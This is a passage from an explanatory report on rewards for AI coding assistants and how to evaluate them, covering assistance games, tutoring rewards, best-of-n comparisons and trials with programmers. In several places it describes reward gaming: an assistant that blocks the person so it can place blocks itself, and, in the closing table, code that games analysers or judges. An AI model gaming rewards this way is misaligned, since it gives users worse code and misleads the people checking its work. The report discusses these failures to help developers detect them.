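| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 people (p = 0.015, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03). The difference in relevance was not significant. People accepted Empower's suggestions 31% more often (p = 0.0002), but that p-value is about what you get by treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. The evidence is weaker than it looks because only 18 people judged those suggestions, and some presumably accept suggestions more readily than others.

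A higher acceptance rate also doesn't mean that people used more of the assistant's code. The figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were about half as long on average, so deleting a quarter less text isn't clearly an improvement per character.

The main uncertainty is why people preferred Empower's assistant, which interrupted less often and wrote less each time. The study didn't compare it with a simpler assistant that made short, infrequent suggestions, which might have pleased people just as much. Participants mainly reported a preference, and the reported results don't show whether they solved more problems with Empower or could do more afterwards. The study is useful evidence that an assistant should stop sooner, but it doesn't yet show that Empower leaves people more capable.

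### Inferring the person's goal

In an assistance game, by contrast, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the goal that determines the reward, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. The assistant gains nothing by merely persuading the person that the work is good.

Until recently, researchers had solved such games only when they had a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, with one of about 10^400 possible structures on a small grid as the goal. Either player can place or break blocks. A correct action adds 1 to the shared reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1.

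Ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then separated guessing the goal from choosing an action. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, using those predictions to estimate the reward. If the person breaks one block from a wall that the assistant built too high, the assistant infers the right height and removes the rest of the row.

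Training the assistant required a simulated person. The best one combined planning with imitation of five people, whom the researchers had recorded over 18 building sessions. This simulated person needed 245 placing and breaking actions to build a house by itself and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

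In one variant, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, to give PPO a clearer signal. They warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from acting and placing the blocks itself. A coding assistant rewarded for each accepted line would have a similar incentive to write code before the programmer has had time to think.

The shared reward removes that incentive but doesn't favour guidance, because a correct block counts the same whoever places it. Once the assistant is sure of the goal, it does best by building as much of the house as it can. That suits a person who wants a house but not one who wants to learn to build. The framework would allow the shared reward to include what the person can do later, but the reward in this environment doesn't.

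Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could apply to language models. The goal might be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the person, and the assistant would earn reward for code that passes them all. This would encourage it to ask questions and look for bugs the person hadn't noticed. They did not build this system, which would need a good simulated programmer and a realistic range of goals. Empower needs neither, but it does not test whether the program is the one the person wanted.

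### When people don't want more choices

Empowerment measures a person's influence over what happens, regardless of what they want to happen. A website owner who asks for sensible username rules may want a working form without having to make more decisions. Presenting ten ways to write the rules would increase the owner's influence but waste their time. The measure also doesn't distinguish between good and bad options, so being able to delete every account by accident would count too.

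Empower's estimate also has a problem of its own, because predictability is an imperfect guide to importance. Whether a programmer calls a variable `i`, `index` or `position` is hard to predict and affects the later text, where the name reappears, but the program works the same way. A line that silently ignores an error can matter, yet it may be common enough in the training data for the assistant to complete it, and the programmer may accept it without thinking.

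The rule may even put the help in the wrong place for a beginner. An experienced programmer will be glad to have the boilerplate written and to choose between `$` and `\Z` alone. A beginner can probably type the boilerplate slowly but needs help with that choice, which is where Empower stops. A tutor would stop there too, but would then ask what each symbol matches and suggest a test.

### What guidance costs

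The other objection is that guiding someone takes longer than doing the task for them. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked only about concepts took 2.5 minutes (13%) longer than those who had the assistant write everything. Many employers would accept that delay if it usually meant a quiz score of 65% instead of 39%. But these were short exercises, and the people had chosen their own approach. On a task that takes an agent ten minutes and a person all day, guidance would add far more time.

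The following reward, which nobody has tested, shows what the choice depends on:

reward = success now + w × success later without help − 0.01 × minutes of the person's time.

The weight w is how much the person cares about managing alone next time. Suppose the assistant can fix the username bug with five minutes of the newcomer's attention and leave the newcomer with a 30% chance of fixing a similar bug alone. Guiding the newcomer takes 30 minutes, succeeds 90% of the time and raises that chance to 70%.

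| | Do it | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Success now | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cost of time | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Success later | 0.3w | 0.7w |
| Reward | 0.95 + 0.3w | 0.60 + 0.7w |

Guiding is better only if w is above 0.875, which means the person values being able to fix the next bug almost as much as having this one fixed. That is probably true of the newcomer but not of the website's owner. Training with a single value of w for everyone would produce an assistant that either lectures the owner or does the newcomer's work.

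The same person may also want different things on the same day, such as help learning a new library and a finished script for a chore. An assistant could try to infer which one they want, as in an assistance game, but a wrong guess either way is annoying. Asking is less trouble, and some products already let the user choose. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's study mode and the learning mode in Claude Code. A developer could train for this by stating the preference in the prompt and using a different w for each setting. The term for later success is still the hard part, and in every tutoring reward described here it comes from a simulated student.

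## Testing whether the training worked

Suppose a developer trains a coding model with a quality reward, and the reward rises steadily throughout the run. The model has learned to score well, but its code may be no better. Four checks help to find out, and each catches a different error:

1. Measure the code with something that was not part of the reward. This catches a model that has learned to raise its score without improving its code.
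2. Compare the trained model with the untrained one at the same computing cost. This catches gains that the developer could have had by drawing several answers and keeping the best.
3. Check that correctness has not fallen. This catches tidy programs that don't work.
4. Have people find errors in the code, extend it and decide whether to merge it. This catches gains that exist only in automated measurements.

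The order saves money, because a model that fails a cheap check doesn't need the expensive ones.

### A measure that was not the reward

Published studies seldom measure anything besides correctness and the quality they target. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 526 measured correctness, but only 70 measured any other quality outside their target. Of the 124 studies that trained a model, 15 did so. About one study in six used human evaluation.

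An analysis tool left out of the reward is not always an independent check on the training. Kadam trained two models with a reward that combined tests with findings from three analysers, then counted maintainability issues with a fourth, SonarQube. SonarQube also imported the other three tools' reports, so its count partly overlapped with the reward. Kadam therefore gave more weight to other measures, including cognitive complexity (a count of branches that gives extra weight to nested ones), two judge models from different companies, and tests that try to exploit security holes.

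The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Of 29 published techniques for writing secure code, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a security detector than a simple baseline, but only six produced a larger share of programs that were both secure and working. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed a static analyser's checks.

A judge model needs checking too. On one benchmark in the review, judges' readability scores for Python had almost no correlation with people's (0.02), while the scores from Kadam's judge had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's own ratings of 440 programs. Neither figure can be assumed for a new judge, so a developer should compare its scores with people's on the kind of code the trained model will write.

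### The same budget without training

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a ranker scores highest. It can use the same information as a quality reward without any training. Suppose an untrained model writes clean code 30% of the time and a trained one 70% of the time. If the ranker always recognises clean code, the best of four untrained answers is clean 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, slightly more often than a single answer from the trained model.

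Kadam compared ten techniques on four models, allowing 1, 4, 8 or 16 model calls per program. Best-of-n selection discarded programs that failed the examples in the task description, then chose the remaining one with the least serious analyser findings. The table shows some results for Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model. The analyser loop sent the model up to three findings at a time to fix. The instruction and the trained model also used best-of-four selection, so every row except the first had a limit of four calls.

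| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score, out of 5 | HumanEval+ problems solved | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
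| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

On all four models, the analyser loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, but the judge gave its code a lower score. Its advantage was almost entirely in the analysers' own counts. Reinforcement learning also reduced the issue count, but its small leads in complexity and judge's score were within the margin of error. On the other, slightly smaller Gemma model, the judge scored the trained version 0.17 points higher. The instruction helped only because of the selection that followed it; with a single call, it raised the issue count from 26.5 to 33.6.

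For a developer, it may be more useful to compare one answer from the trained model with the best of several from the untrained one. A single answer from the trained Gemma 4 31B had 23.7 issues per 1,000 lines, more than the best of four from the untrained model. For the smaller model, the two were about equal (20.2 issues with training, compared with 20.7 for best-of-four), so the choice depends on how many programs the developer will generate. If training costs $1,000 and each call costs one cent, best-of-four adds three cents per program, and the training pays for itself after about 33,000 programs.

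Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including REAL, PurpCode and MaintainCoder. Where possible, Kadam first checked that each one reproduced a result from its own paper, and 48 of the 52 that allowed such a check came within 5%. Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 improved every measure of the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-n on their main target, the results were:

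- 1 technique was better by more than the margin of error
- 43 were too close to call
- 22 were worse

If no technique had any advantage, 95% intervals would still produce 66 × 2.5% ≈ 1.7 wins by chance. CodeChain's win, the only one, is therefore not good evidence that it works better than sampling.

This comparison somewhat favors the best-of-n reference, which used about four calls per program, while nearly all the trained models used one. Three of the ten training techniques improved every target measure relative to a best-of-two reference, and none did relative to the larger one, although these counts ignore the margins of error. Those margins were wide, typically about six points either way on the main security measure, so a technique could have had a moderate benefit that the test could not distinguish from no benefit.

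Kadam's study has other limits. It is a single-author preprint funded by the author's employer, and the other human raters were the author's colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies, extracted their data, judged the code and was one of the models tested, though a second judge, from OpenAI, gave broadly similar results. The tasks were mostly single Python functions, and Gemma 4 31B solved only 15.5% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long changes to real codebases, compared with 75.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. A technique that adds nothing to Gemma's short functions might still help a stronger agent in a large project. The training runs were also modest, lasting from several hours to a few days and adjusting only a small set of added weights.

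Even so, the comparison takes few resources, and a developer can repeat it with any model and reward. If best-of-n matches the trained model on independent measures, the training has at most saved computing power.

### When the model simply became more capable

Code quality can also improve because a model has become better at programming in general. Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the ones that solved more new contest problems had far fewer maintainability issues (correlation −0.96) and higher scores from the judge (0.90). Their programs' speed was hardly related to capability. When agents repeatedly extended their own code, the more capable models' code was also less eroded.

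Those models scored from 22% to 70% on the contest problems, and the pattern may not hold among models with closer scores. *PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models that run on local hardware and found that neither size nor correctness predicted which one wrote the most maintainable code. In SlopCodeBench, too, later Claude Opus models wrote code that worked more often but was no cleaner. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, since *PreMaQ* used the maintainability index, which can rank programs differently than an analyser's warnings do.

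To check whether an improvement came from the quality reward, a developer can train a second copy of the model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, with the test reward alone. Any improvement that both copies share did not come from the quality reward. Yao and colleagues made this comparison for REAL.

### Whether correctness has fallen

In the table, reinforcement learning lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+, an older set of short programming problems, by almost eight points, and the analyser loop lowered it by ten. The loop lowered the score even though it kept a revision only if the revision passed the tests the model could see. Neither method lowered scores on problems from contests held after the models' training.

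Kadam offers two explanations. Models may have seen HumanEval+ solutions in training, in which case any change to how they write code could disturb a memorised answer. Or the losses may be a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves 96% of the problems can lose much more than it can gain. Kadam's data can't separate the two. Either way, a developer should test on recent problems with hidden tests and not rely on one old benchmark.

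Best-of-n can also reduce correctness. With 16 samples, Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ fell from 96.1% to 90.9%. The ranker places programs with fewer findings higher, so with more candidates it probably selected more very short programs that passed the visible examples but failed the hidden tests. A trained model may therefore be correct more often than best-of-n but less often than the original model in a single attempt, so the developer needs to compare it with both.

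Failing to detect a loss does not show that there was none. The new contest set had 155 problems and a margin of error of about six points, so a loss of four points could easily have gone unnoticed. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to approve the model only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Reducing the margin from six points to two takes about nine times as many problems, or roughly 1,400.

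Broken programs can also distort the quality scores. Kadam measured the maintainability of every program, working or not, so a technique that produced more short, failed programs might have scored higher because of them. Comparing quality only on the tasks that both models solved avoids this.

### Three tests with people

To test legibility, the developer can measure how long people take to find a planted error. The steps might be as follows:

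1. Choose tasks that both the trained and the untrained model solved.
2. Insert the same kind of error into both solutions, such as a missing check for an empty username. Leave half of the programs unaltered, so that readers can't do well by reporting an error every time.
3. Give each reader only one version of each program, chosen at random, with a time limit.
4. Compare the share of errors that readers found within the limit, as well as their times. An average over successful readers alone would leave out everyone who gave up.

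Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than a model's own. A second round with programs the model wrote that failed hidden tests would show whether readers can catch the mistakes it makes.

Maintainability needs a different task, in which developers who have never seen the code receive a change request and one of the two versions. They should make the change without an agent, and they are timed until their code passes hidden tests. Each developer should work on code from both models, but on different tasks, so that a fast programmer doesn't give either model an advantage. A few people may get stuck for hours, so the ratio of typical times is a safer measure than the difference between averages.

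In a blinded acceptance test, maintainers decide whether they would merge a patch without knowing which model wrote it. The test should include some human-written patches, because maintainers reject many of those too. Maintainers may still recognise a model by its habits, such as long comments. Asking them afterwards to guess where each patch came from would show how well the blinding worked.

### How many reviews it takes

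Suppose maintainers accept 50% of the untrained model's patches, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 60%. The usual approximation for the number of reviews per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here,

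n ≈ 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385,

so the developer needs about 770 reviews in total. If each takes 20 minutes, that is more than 250 hours of maintainers' time. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Acceptance rises from 50% to | Reviews per model |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 385 |
| 70% | about 90 |

METR's study of maintainers included about 59 AI patches per model. A comparison of two models with that many reviews each would reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 points or more.

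The formula treats every review as independent. If a few strict maintainers review most of one model's patches, the result can be wrong even with 770 reviews. Dividing each maintainer's reviews equally between the models prevents this.

Testing both models on the same tasks can also reduce the number of reviews needed. Suppose maintainers reach different verdicts on the two patches for 30% of tasks, favouring the trained model on 20% and the untrained one on 10%. The rise is still ten points, but about 235 pairs of patches, or 470 reviews, are enough. A maintainer who reviews both patches may judge the second in light of the first, so the order should be random.

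### What METR's trials of developer speed teach

METR's study of how AI affects programmers' speed is the best-known model for a trial with working programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the task took. Because METR randomized tasks instead of people, each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill mattered less.

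The first trial ran from February to June 2025. A second began that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

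The slowdown of early 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) is more definite. It describes a "material acceleration" and says the true effect is probably larger than the raw figures.

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, and METR considers the measurements unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Those were often the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, so the trial probably underestimated AI's benefit.

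During the trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran agents on several tasks at once and couldn't say how long each had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, which a comparison of times wouldn't show.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and does not present the figure as a best guess.

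A developer comparing a trained model with its predecessor can avoid many of these problems. Participants have an AI assistant for every task, so they have less reason to decline to take part or to hold back tasks, and they needn't know which version they are using. Measuring how long each task takes is still difficult if participants run several agents at once. METR is considering short, intensive trials with better pay, and fixed tasks that everyone has to attempt. Either would make it easier to require participants to work on one task at a time, although fixed tasks are less realistic than people's own projects. METR also considered assigning each person to one condition for the whole trial, but that needs more people to detect the same effect.

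To show whether an assistant has left people more capable, the trial would also need a later task that everyone does alone.

### Matching the test to the reward

A developer who can run only one or two tests with people should choose those most likely to expose the weakness of the reward it used. Some of the failures below have occurred in experiments, but those for next-author success are still predictions.

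| Reward | Likeliest failure | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Test reward | Code that passes but ignores untested parts of the request | Blinded review by maintainers against the full request |
| Preference score | Longer or more persuasive answers that are no more correct | Timed judgments of answers whose correctness the researchers know |
| Tests plus a static analyser | Empty programs, or functions split only to lower a score | Hidden tests, then time to extend the code |
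| Judge model or rubric | Features that appeal to that judge but don't help readers | A judge from another developer, then blinded ratings by people |
| Next author's success | Unneeded features, or conventions that only similar models can follow | New kinds of change, made by different agents and by people |
| Small verifier's approval | Solutions that the verifier can check but people can't | Timed search for errors by people, including errors from a sneaky prover |
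| Verifier's approval of a translator | A smooth argument that omits a step or hides the solver's mistake | Timed judgments that include problems the solver got wrong |
| Whole conversation with a simulated user | Needless questions, or habits that suit only that simulator | A different simulator, then real users' time and results |
| Simulated student's success | Giving away the answer | A new problem that real students solve later without the tutor |
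| Reward shared with a person | Doing all the work once the goal is clear | A similar task that the person does alone |
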